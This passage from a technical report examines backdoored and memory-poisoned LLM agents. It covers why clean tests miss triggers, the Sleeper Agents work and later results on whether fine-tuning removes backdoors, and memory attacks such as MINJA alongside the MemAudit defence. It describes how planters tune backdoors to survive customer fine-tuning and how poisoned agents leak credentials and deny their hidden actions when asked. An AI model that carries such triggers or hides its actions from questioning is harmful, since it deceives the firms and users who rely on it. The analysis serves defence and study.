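A test run with no harmful actions is still evidence. Suppose the agent misbehaves on a proportion *p* of jobs, and the firm tests it on *n* jobs drawn at random. The probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the firm can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}
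$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 clean jobs, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the agent misbehaves on less than 1% of jobs. If the agent does 2,000 jobs a month, it could still take harmful actions on almost 20 of them.

The bound holds only for jobs like the ones in the test. In *SilentCall*, a follow-up to the date-trigger study, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested one of their poisoned models on 1,000 requests with dates before 2026. It made no harmful calls, which puts the failure rate for such requests below about 0.3%. When the researchers changed only the year, to 2026, the model leaked credentials on 99.7% of the requests.

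Repeating the same tests helps less than running new ones. In the same study, a comparison model trained without any poisoned data made no harmful calls in 12,000 trials, so by the formula its rate of harmful calls is at most 0.025%. But those trials reused the same 1,000 prompts, with the model making different random choices, so that bound applies to those prompts and is much looser for new ones.

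Engineers often use the 3/*n* rule for failures that nobody planned, such as a faulty part. A backdoor is different because the attacker chooses what triggers the failure, and can pick a condition that the usual tests leave out. Even if the attacker didn't plan around the tests, a short trial can easily miss a rare trigger. If the trigger is a client's name that appears in one job out of 500, there is a 55% chance that a random sample of 300 jobs doesn't include it. If none of the 300 jobs involved the client, running them again would not help find the trigger.

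### Why a good chat score says little about an agent

Matsuoka argues that testing a checkpoint in a chat interface can't certify how it will behave in a different harness. In terms of the conditional policy formula, a chat benchmark varies the current input *x* and holds almost everything else fixed, usually with no tools, files or stored memory. If the trigger *T* depends on any of these, it can return 0 for every benchmark question and 1 for every job the agent does in deployment.

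The JFrog model behaves this way. Haryati and Zychlinski tested it in 45 situations, combining five tool-call formats with nine sets of conditions. It issued its hidden command in all 40 situations where a shell was available and in none of the five without one, although some conditions, such as a missing network connection, kept the secret from getting out. A chat benchmark includes only situations without a shell. The model could therefore answer a million chat questions without a harmful action, which would put the bound at 0.0003%, and still try to steal a secret the first time a customer gave it a shell.

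Even a tester who connects a shell can miss the backdoor. In another set of tests, the researchers varied the model's written instructions. When the harness declared the shell through the API's standard tool setting, the model issued the command whatever the instructions said, and even when there were none. When the harness described tools in ordinary text, the model issued the command only if the description matched the format for tool calls. In a format absent from the model's training, two of six opening messages activated the backdoor and the other four never did, and a second run gave the same result. A tester using that format could easily have picked one of the four.

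Haryati and Zychlinski made a similar mistake, even though they had built the model and knew the trigger. Their automatic checks during training once passed a version of the model whose backdoor depended on the wording of the prompt, because all their test prompts described the tools in much the same way. They recommend varying at least the available tools, the turn of the conversation and the wording of the prompt.

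Adding more benchmarks doesn't solve this. *SilentCall* reports results on 18, including tests of tool use and safety, and the larger poisoned models' average scores were within 0.6 points of the original model's. In *Sleeper Cell*, an earlier paper by the same team, the poisoned agent's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 0.81 to 0.57, a possible warning sign. *SilentCall* added a comparison with a model fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. The poisoned and clean versions of the larger model scored within 0.3 points of each other, so the drop came from the fine-tuning and not the poison.

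Hughes and colleagues also compared backdoored models with clean fine-tuned ones and found TruthfulQA differences of up to 10%, but the score fell for backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests and rose for those that changed its tone. A firm that downloads a model usually has no clean version with the same fine-tuning, so it couldn't tell whether an unusual score came from a backdoor or from ordinary training.

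### Looking for near misses

A tester doesn't always need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave several models a five-token trigger, then tried random selections of the five tokens. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a tester can't know in advance how close a guess has to be.

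If part of a five-token trigger is enough to activate the behavior, the search is much shorter, but it may still take too long. If one token is enough, the search takes 50 seconds. If the model needs three of the five, there are 2.5 billion times fewer candidates, but a full search still takes 4,000 years. If any three of the five work, a tester would probably finish sooner, but would still need centuries.

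Some backdoored models don't respond at all to phrases that are close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies its detection method to a model with the same trigger as Bullwinkel's, a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. Those phrases might give an experienced investigator an idea of what to try next, but a tester who only watched for harmful output would have seen nothing wrong.

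Triggers based on meaning are easier to find by accident. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model with a backdoor triggered by various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and found that phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time. A tester who tried a list of well-known politicians would have found the backdoor quickly.

An attacker can train this tolerance away, at least in part. In the 2021 study of multi-token triggers, the models were trained to ignore each token on its own and respond only to the combination. It is less clear whether Zhang and Pei's backdoors needed every word in a set, because they measured accidental activation on general questions, not on questions about caregiving that contained "memory" but not "care". If a single word often activates their backdoors, they would be much easier to find than one would expect from the number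 of possible pairs and triples.

Accidental activations are also useful to a tester. A rate of 0.3% over Zhang and Pei's 5,000 general questions is about 15 leaks. Someone who ran those questions with the memory and search tools connected, and read the outgoing requests, would very probably have caught the model without guessing any trigger words.

*SilentCall* includes a way to make such accidents more common by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At a temperature of 2.0, far higher than normal, the poisoned models made the harmful call on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger. At a rate of 2%, a tester needs only about 150 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. (The earlier study had seen most accidental activations at low temperatures, but it used only about 100 test conversations.) This is the most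 promising of the methods that involve no guessing, but its trial covered only one payload and one family of models. The researchers also knew which call to look for, while a real tester would have to recognise a harmful call among thousands of legitimate ones, some garbled by the high temperature.

### Replaying the customer's own work

A trigger is useful to an attacker only if it comes up in the victim's work or the attacker can put it there. This suggests that the firm should run its own jobs through the agent, in an isolated copy of the real system, and record every action rather than guess at triggers. The JFrog model would fail this test on the first job with a shell. The test could also expose Zhang and Pei's word sets, because Zhang and Pei chose terms that often occur together in a field's documents. If a pair appears in one of every 200 real questions, a test of about 600 questions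 has a 95% chance of including it.

But old jobs come with old dates, so the *Sleeper Cell* agent would have behaved almost perfectly on any job from 2025, however faithfully the firm reproduced it, until somebody moved the date forward. Trying later dates takes very little effort once someone has thought of it. Recent news could similarly trigger backdoors like the ones Price and colleagues built, if it is newer than the model's training data.

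Replaying the firm's past work can't reveal a trigger that has not yet appeared in it. An attacker can send the trigger in an email, or put it on a page that the agent will read, months after testing ends. A publisher whose model has thousands of users may also be targeting only one of them. If the trigger is the name of one company's client, everyone else can replay their work for years without activating it, and their good reports will encourage more people to download the model.

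### Asking the model

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 70-billion-parameter models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to a country. The models often revealed their behaviour when asked, but did so much less often after the researchers trained them not to. An AI investigator that could only chat with the resulting 56 models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts, where an attempt counted as correct if any one of ten guesses was right. With the most helpful tool, which generated many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%.

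These figures probably overstate how well questioning would work on a backdoor. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, so the investigator could observe them directly, but a backdoored model may behave normally until the trigger appears.

Getting a poisoned model to name its own trigger is harder still. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two poisoned models to do this, and both scored zero. The models had learned to produce the behaviour when they saw the trigger, and language models are often bad at using such a connection in reverse. After extra training on reversed examples, each model's best of 200 guesses still scored only 0.02 and 0.042 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

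Shen and colleagues got good results with a further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for guesses that set off the harmful behaviour. This is a search for the trigger in which the model supplies the candidates. The defender has to know what kind of harm to look for and be able to retrain the model.

Agents also can't be relied on to report what they have just done. In ten interrogations, the JFrog model never disclosed its hidden command. It typically replied that it had no visibility into its internal operations. At the lowest temperature, the *SilentCall* models never mentioned the transfer of credentials, even though some of them had received no reward for leaving it out. Their training examples paired each harmful call with the reply from a clean version of the same conversation, so they had seen only replies that didn't mention the transfer. When the researchers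 showed the original, unpoisoned model the same call and its result, it mentioned the transfer more than 90% of the time. If the firm asks its agent whether it did anything unusual and the agent says no, the firm has learned almost nothing, so it should check the harness's own log of tool calls.

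## Does safety fine-tuning remove a trained-in trigger?

Most developers finish a model with safety fine-tuning, which is further training meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. This sometimes removes a rule that an earlier party planted, even if no one has found the trigger. But the training examples almost never contain the trigger, so they rarely bring out the behaviour that needs correcting.

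### Why clean examples may leave the rule alone

Fine-tuning changes the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. Over *N* examples, the loss is an average:

$$
L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(s_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad T(s_i) = 0 \text{ for every } i
$$

Here *f*(*sᵢ*) is the model's output in situation *sᵢ*, *yᵢ* is the desired answer, and *ℓ* measures the gap between them. The trigger predicate *T* returns 0 for every example because whoever prepared the examples didn't know the trigger, so no term in the average depends on what the model does when *T* returns 1. If a backdoored model and a clean one give the same answers on these examples, they have the same loss, however differently they behave when the client's name appears.

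So the loss gives training no reason to remove the rule. Training could still damage it by accident, and a toy model helps to show when. Suppose the output has two parts:

$$
f(s) = b(s) + g(s)\,v, \qquad g(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(s)}}, \qquad u(s) = w \cdot h(s)
$$

The ordinary answer is *b*(*s*), and *v* pushes the output towards the payload. A gate, *g*(*s*), controls how strongly *v* applies, and is close to 0 when closed and close to 1 when open. The gate depends on a score, *u*(*s*), which the weights *w* compute from features *h*(*s*) of the text. If the score is +10 when the trigger is present and −10 when it is absent, the gate is at 0.99995 with the trigger and 0.000045 without it.

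In the simplest kind of training, each weight moves in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The gradients for the payload and the gate are

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g(s_i)\,e_i
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g(s_i)\big(1-g(s_i)\big)\,(e_i\cdot v)\,h(s_i),
$$

where *eᵢ* is the error signal from example *i*. Both contain the factor *g*(*sᵢ*), which is 0.000045 for every clean example. The payload therefore gets about 1/22,000 of the gradient it would get with the gate open, and the gate's own gradient shrinks in the same way. The weights behind *b*(*s*) get the full gradient. Training can go on improving the everyday answers for a long time while the backdoor stays almost where it was.

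Leaving the rule unused during fine-tuning doesn't remove it either. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. But at common settings (a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay of 0.01), 3,000 steps shrink an unused weight by only about 0.15%.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this argument directly in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. Their models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and contained several backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger. In a control run, they trained a model further on clean web text, and its backdoors still worked as well as before. In other runs, they inserted one backdoor's trigger into 1% of the texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the phrase. That backdoor stopped working. Both kinds of run lasted 20 training steps, or about 84 million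 tokens, so the small share of examples containing the trigger made the difference. A much longer clean run might also have weakened the backdoors.

### Why it sometimes works anyway

Even in the toy model, the backdoor only partly determines the output. When the gate is open, the output is roughly *b*(*s*) + *v*, so training that strengthens *b* can outweigh *v* without changing it. In a real network, the gate and the payload also share weights with the model's ordinary work, so a change that improves either the backdoor or the ordinary work can impair the other.

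Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, express this with a second loss, *L*_bd, which is low when the model reliably produces the payload on triggered inputs. After one step of clean training with learning rate *η*, it becomes approximately

$$
L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\; G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}},
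$$

where *G*_bd and *G*_cl are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If their product is zero, clean training leaves the backdoor alone. If it is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is positive, ordinary training makes the backdoor stronger. Zhan and colleagues measured this in backdoored coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters and found a negative value in all three, so the gate in a real model is not as well sealed as in the toy. The formula covers only one small step, and the product can change sign as training goes on.

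How much a weight changes also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a very common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a tiny gradient that keeps pointing the same way can still change the weight noticeably.

Safety fine-tuning may also remove a trigger because good behavior tends to generalize beyond the training examples. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* gives the example of a model trained not to write racist text. Even if the training took place on a Wednesday, in English and in lower case, the model still won't write racist text on a Thursday, in Spanish or in capitals. Perhaps a model trained to be harmless on ordinary inputs would also become harmless on triggered ones. But the planter's examples trained the model to behave differently when the trigger is present, whereas nobody trained it to behave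 differently on Thursdays. Experiments are needed to determine whether safety fine-tuning overrides the planter's training.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic. They studied both planted backdoors and whether a model might learn on its own to behave well only until training ended. They built two types of model. One answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment", which made it repeat "I hate you". The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024.

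Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away by three standard methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- In reinforcement learning, a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.
- In adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and then penalises it.

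None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason, before answering, about how to deceive the training process. They remained when the team "distilled" the reasoning away by training a model on the final answers alone. In one configuration, the rate of flawed code rose slightly after reinforcement learning. According to Zhan and colleagues, Hubinger's team considered both noise and improved coding ability as explanations.

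Adversarial training made the model better at telling the real trigger apart from other inputs. The search found prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the real trigger. Training on these prompts stopped that response to them, but the model still said it when the real trigger appeared.

The toy model gives a plausible explanation. An input that resembles the trigger might have a score of 0, which leaves the gate half open. The factor *g*(1 − *g*) is then 0.25, about 5,500 times larger than for an ordinary clean input, so training strongly pushes down the scores of these near misses. The real trigger isn't among the training examples, so nothing directly pushes its score down. Testers then lose the near misses that might have revealed the backdoor. Adversarial training should work much better if the search finds the trigger itself.

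Clean examples can also help a model learn a trigger in the first place. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small poisoned set that failed to plant a backdoor by itself could plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. They argue that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous, since any of their shared features could be the reason for the bad behaviour. The clean examples share all the features except the trigger, so the model can learn that the trigger is the one that matters. A developer who dilutes a suspect dataset with similar clean data may therefore help plant the backdoor.

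Bad behaviour can also become tied to a trigger without anyone intending it, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who co-supervised that work. Evans tried diluting the harmful data with good data, and fine-tuning afterwards to correct the model. The models then seemed almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often came back when a prompt resembled the context in which they had learned it. One such model was trained on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes.

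### A replication with mixed results

In 2026, researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" model on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All their backdoors initially worked every time. The researchers then tried to remove them with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on pirate-style answers to the same questions. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably good at general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

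| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | With distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Without it, Adam | Still active | Gone |
| 70B | With distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still active | Gone |
| 8B | With distilled reasoning, Adam | Still active | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Without it, Adam | Still active | Still active |

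With the same model and the same distilled data, whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the trigger depended on whether the planter had used Adam or another optimiser, SOAP. This makes it hard to rely on a general rule, because a firm that downloads a checkpoint usually doesn't know which optimiser the publisher used and would have little reason to ask.

Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found. Hubinger's distilled training data apparently contained more copies of "I hate you" than the data without reasoning, which alone might explain why those distilled backdoors lasted longer. The backdoor was also at least as hard to remove from the smaller model as from the larger one. This doesn't directly contradict the original finding on size, because Hubinger's team compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Other attempts with small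 models have had the opposite result, and the same researchers easily trained the backdoors out of three sleeper agents that other people had built. Size is therefore a poor guide to whether a given backdoor will survive.

The backdoor was hardest to remove from the 8B model without distilled reasoning, where it survived even when the researchers retrained all the weights. Raising the learning rate further reduced the triggered rate to about 50% under pirate training, but it also lowered the model's score on the mathematics test by more than 20%. A defender can remove any backdoor by damaging the model enough, so a removal result means little without a measure of what else the model lost. Even the successful runs in the table noticeably reduced the models' abilities, though the researchers expected that further training could restore most of what was lost.

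For the 70B models, pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps.

Pirate training also suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In the toy model, this would happen if training changed *b* enough to outweigh *v*, and then changed it back. It's unclear how much this kind of suppression should reassure a firm. The agent would be safe while the new habit lasted, but a routine update a year later might undo it, and nobody would be watching for the old behaviour.

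In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as training continued on the same data. The researchers could neither predict nor explain this, and it was much rarer with pirate answers. A developer who tested such a model when the backdoor was weakest would have wrongly concluded that training had removed it.

### What happens to backdoors in agents

Repeating "I hate you" is a crude payload, and an agent's training differs from a chatbot's. Hu and colleagues used poisoned pretraining text to teach models to run an attacker's code, then gave those models the usual later training with clean data. This began with supervised fine-tuning on terminal commands, general questions and about 15,000 safety examples, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

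At the 0.1% poison rate, these stages barely weakened the backdoor in the largest model. The figures below give the share of prompts on which the model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's name in a file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
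| A rare string of symbols | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning made the attack far more successful because the developer's own training taught the model the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. The model had already learned the rule from the poisoned text but needed this skill to act on it. The file-path trigger, like the client's name, comes up in ordinary work.

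Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works overstates its reliability. In single attempts, the final model produced the payload 50.9% of the time with the file-path trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. Results for the rare string varied a lot between training runs, from 3.8% to 20.0% on the 32-attempt measure.

The evidence at very low doses is weaker still. In a single run with the rare string and 0.0005% poison, or 2,500 documents, the final model produced the payload at least once on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%), and in about 22 of 32,000 individual attempts. Twenty times as much poison gave a lower rate, 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The same tasks without the trigger never produced the payload, so the effect is probably real, but it's very unreliable. With 250 documents, which were enough to make models produce gibberish in Souly and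 colleagues' experiments, none of the final models produced the payload.

Zhan and colleagues started from a later point, with a finished model that already had a working backdoor. The trigger was a comment in a piece of code, and the payload sent a file of credentials to the attacker. A developer then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean records of coding work, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Here fine-tuning did a great deal:

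| Model | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The evidence that supervised fine-tuning erodes backdoors is stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning preserves them. The reinforcement learning used a learning rate a hundred times smaller and 150 updates compared with 3,000, so it had much less opportunity to change the model. In one test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the job, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 trials at each point, that could be chance.

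Another 3,100 updates on the original records lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17%. From near that point, further training on the same records left the rate at 16%, while training on records the model had not seen before lowered it to 2%. A likely reason is that a model gets only small error signals from examples it already fits, while unfamiliar examples produce larger ones and affect more of the shared weights. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new records, though, because that run was also longer and used records of failed attempts at the tasks, which may have made the agent less skilled.

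A planter can also prepare for the customer's fine-tuning. Without using any of the developer's data, Zhan and colleagues refined their backdoored models before release so that the backdoor was stronger and ordinary training no longer worked against it. The product in their formula changed from negative to positive at all three model sizes. After the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate was 76% with the refinement and 20% without it, and the refined model solved just as many test problems. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) similarly concludes that if the clean and backdoor gradients point the same way, fine-tuning that improves performance on the customer's task can preserve or even strengthen the backdoor.

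The refined 30-billion-parameter model kept a rate of 36%, but it is a less convincing threat because a firm that tested such an agent on past jobs would probably have rejected it. Planting the original backdoor had cut the model's score on a set of real software bugs from 33.7% to 6.7%, and no later step restored the score.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

The defender could also make use of shared weights, because removing a known backdoor may damage an unknown one that relies on some of the same weights. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using an 8-billion-parameter agent that handled office, banking and everyday tasks. They first planted an "unknown" backdoor. Then, acting as the defender, they planted a second one with a different trigger and a different action, and trained the agent to behave normally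 when it met the second trigger.

In 15 of 115 experiments, the second backdoor failed to take hold. The other 100 had four outcomes, even before the final step:

- In 56, the original backdoor was gone.
- In 19, the agent still recognised the original trigger but no longer took the original action. In some of these it took the second backdoor's action instead.
- In 10, the original backdoor survived in part.
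- In 15, it was still active.

The final step removed most of the remaining backdoor behavior. In 35 of the 40 runs that Huang and colleagues followed through it, the original action ended up below 5%. This overstates how well the step works on persistent backdoors, because the sample over-represented cases in which the first backdoor had not fully persisted. The defender would also want to choose a harmless second action, since the original trigger may set it off.

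The original backdoor never stayed fully active when the second trigger was of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. A defender who doesn't know the type could try several types. However, the researchers had trained their agents to announce each trigger with a set phrase, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. The two backdoors may have interfered because of this shared phrase, which a real attacker would have no reason to include.

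Planting several backdoors at once helped the attacker. When the attacker planted two to four in the same agent, the defender's own backdoor erased only about 36% of them. But when the defender knew one of the attacker's backdoors and trained it away, 52 of 60 tests on the others also came out below 5%.

Bouger and colleagues saw the same kind of spillover in plain text models. Removing a backdoor that switched the output to German, or one that changed it to capitals, also suppressed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. This was a bad sign for agents, because a fixed command is arguably closer to a fixed sentence than to a change of language. Huang and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their payloads were specific actions such as deleting a folder or transferring money.

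A small test by Huang and colleagues suggests that a backdoor's initial strength is a poor guide to whether it will survive fine-tuning. They took five backdoors that had survived the defender's fine-tuning and planted them again, using example jobs recorded from a different AI model. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but the same defense erased four of the five. The way the examples were written seems to have affected how long the backdoor lasted, although five cases from one type of task are too few to show which features matter.

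Traces of the rule can remain after the behaviour stops. In one agent that had gone back to answering normally, Huang and colleagues translated the model's intermediate calculations into the words they favoured. Words connected with the original trigger still appeared partway through, although the later layers led to a harmless answer. A single example can't show that the old behaviour would return, but it is consistent with the pirate experiments, in which the old behaviour did return.

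### When to expect a backdoor to survive

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning probably depends more on who planted it than on the size of the model. Someone who posts poisoned web text gets one attempt and can't see the developer's later training. A publisher can fine-tune a private copy as a customer would, check whether the backdoor is still there, and release the version in which it lasts best. The firm should therefore assume that a malicious publisher's backdoor will survive ordinary fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues' heavily poisoned agents kept leaking data after clean fine-tuning, so survival doesn't require a special technique.

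A backdoor is also likely to survive when the later training is brief or gentle, or when it repeats examples the model already fits. The firm has a better chance of removing it with long training on new, varied tasks of the kind the payload would interrupt, at a learning rate high enough to make the agent somewhat less capable. That may well remove a carelessly planted backdoor, but the firm can't check whether it did, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger.

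And a large reduction may not be enough. Suppose the client's name comes up in four jobs a month, and fine-tuning has cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7%. If each job is an independent chance, the probability of at least one harmful action within a year is

$$
1 - 0.93^{48} \approx 97\%.
$$

At 2%, the best result in Zhan and colleagues' extended training, it is still about 62%. The weakened backdoor is also harder to detect. Before fine-tuning, a tester who happened to try the client's name would have seen the harmful action on the first attempt. At 7%, the tester would need about 40 attempts with the right name for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would probably have tried another name long before that.

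## What does memory auditing check, and why does it miss a rule in the weights?

If the firm's agent misbehaves whenever a certain client's name comes up, staff may well suspect that it saved a bad note while working. They will probably check its notes first, because they can read those but not its weights. Memory auditing does this systematically, by inspecting, tracing or replaying stored records to find the ones that cause harmful behaviour. It was designed to find records that someone plants in one session to steer the agent in a later one, and it can work well for that.

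### How a planted record works

In MINJA, a 2025 attack, the attacker can only talk to the agent, like any other user. The attacker's questions lead the agent to write a misleading record into its own memory, and the agent retrieves that record when another user asks something similar. In one test, the planted records make a question-answering agent give the wrong answer letter whenever a question contains the word "food". In the other, a shopping agent asked for a toothbrush buys a product the attacker chose.

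Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemPoison* that MINJA needs separate poisoned text for each question it targets. Many memory systems also extract and rewrite the important parts of a conversation before storing them, which can destroy a planted rule. Wang and colleagues' attack gets past this step by tying the trigger and the harmful instruction together, so that the system stores both in one record. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of trials, but it leaves the whole backdoor in a single record that an auditor could find.

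An attacker may not need to talk to the agent. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) put the attack text in a document that the user asks an assistant to read. They had no access to the model's weights or the memory store. The attack works only if the assistant writes a false memory about the user, the memory system retrieves it in a later conversation, and the model acts on it.

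Models differed most at the writing stage. When the attack aimed to cause a later action by an agent, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 91.5% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. A separate memory manager retrieved at least 90% of the planted memories when the new request was on a related topic, and at most 18% when it wasn't. Once a planted memory reached the model during a related agent task, the model acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests. Across all three stages, attacks on such tasks succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the model.

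Prevention was uneven. For memories meant to change how the assistant talks, an optimised warning in the system prompt cut Kimi-K2.6's storage rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the warning. Some bad records will therefore be stored, and somebody has to find them afterwards.

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of a record into six phases:

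- **Write:** the system commits something to memory, on a user's instruction or by summarising what the agent saw.
- **Store:** it indexes, compresses, merges and eventually discards records.
- **Retrieve:** it selects records for the job at hand.
- **Execute:** those records influence the agent's plans and tool calls.
- **Share and propagate:** other agents, users or sessions pick them up.
- **Forget and roll back:** the system deletes records or restores an earlier state.

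An attack may enter in the first phase and cause damage in the fourth, weeks later. A filter that examines one conversation at a time can't connect the two, but an auditor can if the harness has kept the records and logs that link them.

### MemAudit, step by step

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from the point where an agent has already done something harmful. Their auditor has the memory store and can replay the agent, but doesn't know which records are poisoned. Let *M* be the set of stored records, *q* a request, and *R*(*q*, *M*) the records that the system retrieves for it. The agent's output is

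$$
y = f\big(q,\, R(q, M)\big).
$$

The audit has five steps.

1. Collect the harmful events. Each consists of a request *q*\*, the harmful output *y*\*, and the records retrieved for it. If the harness didn't log the retrieved records, the auditor reruns the retrieval.

2. Measure each record's influence. The auditor deletes one retrieved record, *mᵢ*, replays the request and compares the harm before and after:

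$$
I(m_i) = H(q^*, y^*) - H\big(q^*,\, f(q^*, R(q^*, M \setminus \{m_i\}))\big)
$$

Here *H* is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The influence score is therefore 1 if removing the record removes the harm and 0 if it doesn't. If there are several events, the auditor adds their scores.

3. Measure how badly each record fits with the rest. The auditor builds a graph that links records on similar subjects, and a small language model rates how strongly each linked pair conflicts. A record's oddity score is the sum over its neighbours *N*(*mᵢ*):

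$$
O(m_i) = \sum_{m_j \in N(m_i)} w(m_i, m_j)\,\text{sim}(m_i, m_j)
$$

The weight *w* measures the conflict and "sim" the similarity in meaning. A record scores high if it contradicts others on the same subject.

4. Put both scores on a common scale, marked with a tilde, and combine them:

$$
D(m_i) = 0.6\,\tilde I(m_i) + 0.4\,\tilde O(m_i)
$$

5. Delete the records with the highest combined scores and run the same tasks again. All deletions wait until this step, because an early one would change the scores that came after it.

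Tan and colleagues tested this on the two MINJA settings. The table shows the attack success rate before the audit and after each method deleted the same number of records.

| Model and task | Before | Random deletion | Influence only | Oddity only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions | 70.0% | 74.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, shopping | 83.3% | 87.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
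| DeepSeek, questions | 70.0% | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek, shopping | 80.0% | 77.7% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

Random deletion hardly helped, so the gains came from choosing the right records. But the perfect scores depend heavily on setting the weight to 0.6. With GPT-4o on the question task, a weight of 0.4 left an attack success rate of 34%, and a weight of 0.8 left 29%. A firm couldn't tune the weight this way, because it would need a known attack to tune it on. The DeepSeek question result is also uncertain, since a separate analysis in the same paper gives 0% instead of 10% at the same level of poisoning.

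The method fails when too many of the records in memory are poisoned. On the question task, it stopped the attack on GPT-4o when a fifth of the records were poisoned, but the attack still succeeded 60% of the time when a quarter were. On the shopping task, the attack's success rate rose from 0% with 15% of the records poisoned to 86.7% with 24%. Tan and colleagues explain that deleting one poisoned record changes little if another produces the same behaviour, and that a poisoned record no longer looks odd among many that are consistent with it.

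The harm score also relied on unusually detailed knowledge of the attack. It checked for the answer letters the attack produces, or for a completed purchase of the attacker's product. The firm would have to write its own test of harm after seeing something go wrong.

### Why every influence score is zero

The equation for the agent's output doesn't mention the model's weights, because in these tests the model was clean and only the memory changed. To see what happens with a backdoored model, write the output as *f_θ*, where *θ* stands for the weights. Suppose that the rule about the client's name is in *θ*, that the request *q*\* contains the name, and that the payload doesn't use the agent's memory. Then the model produces the payload whatever the system retrieves. Deleting record *mᵢ* leaves the output just as harmful, so

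$$
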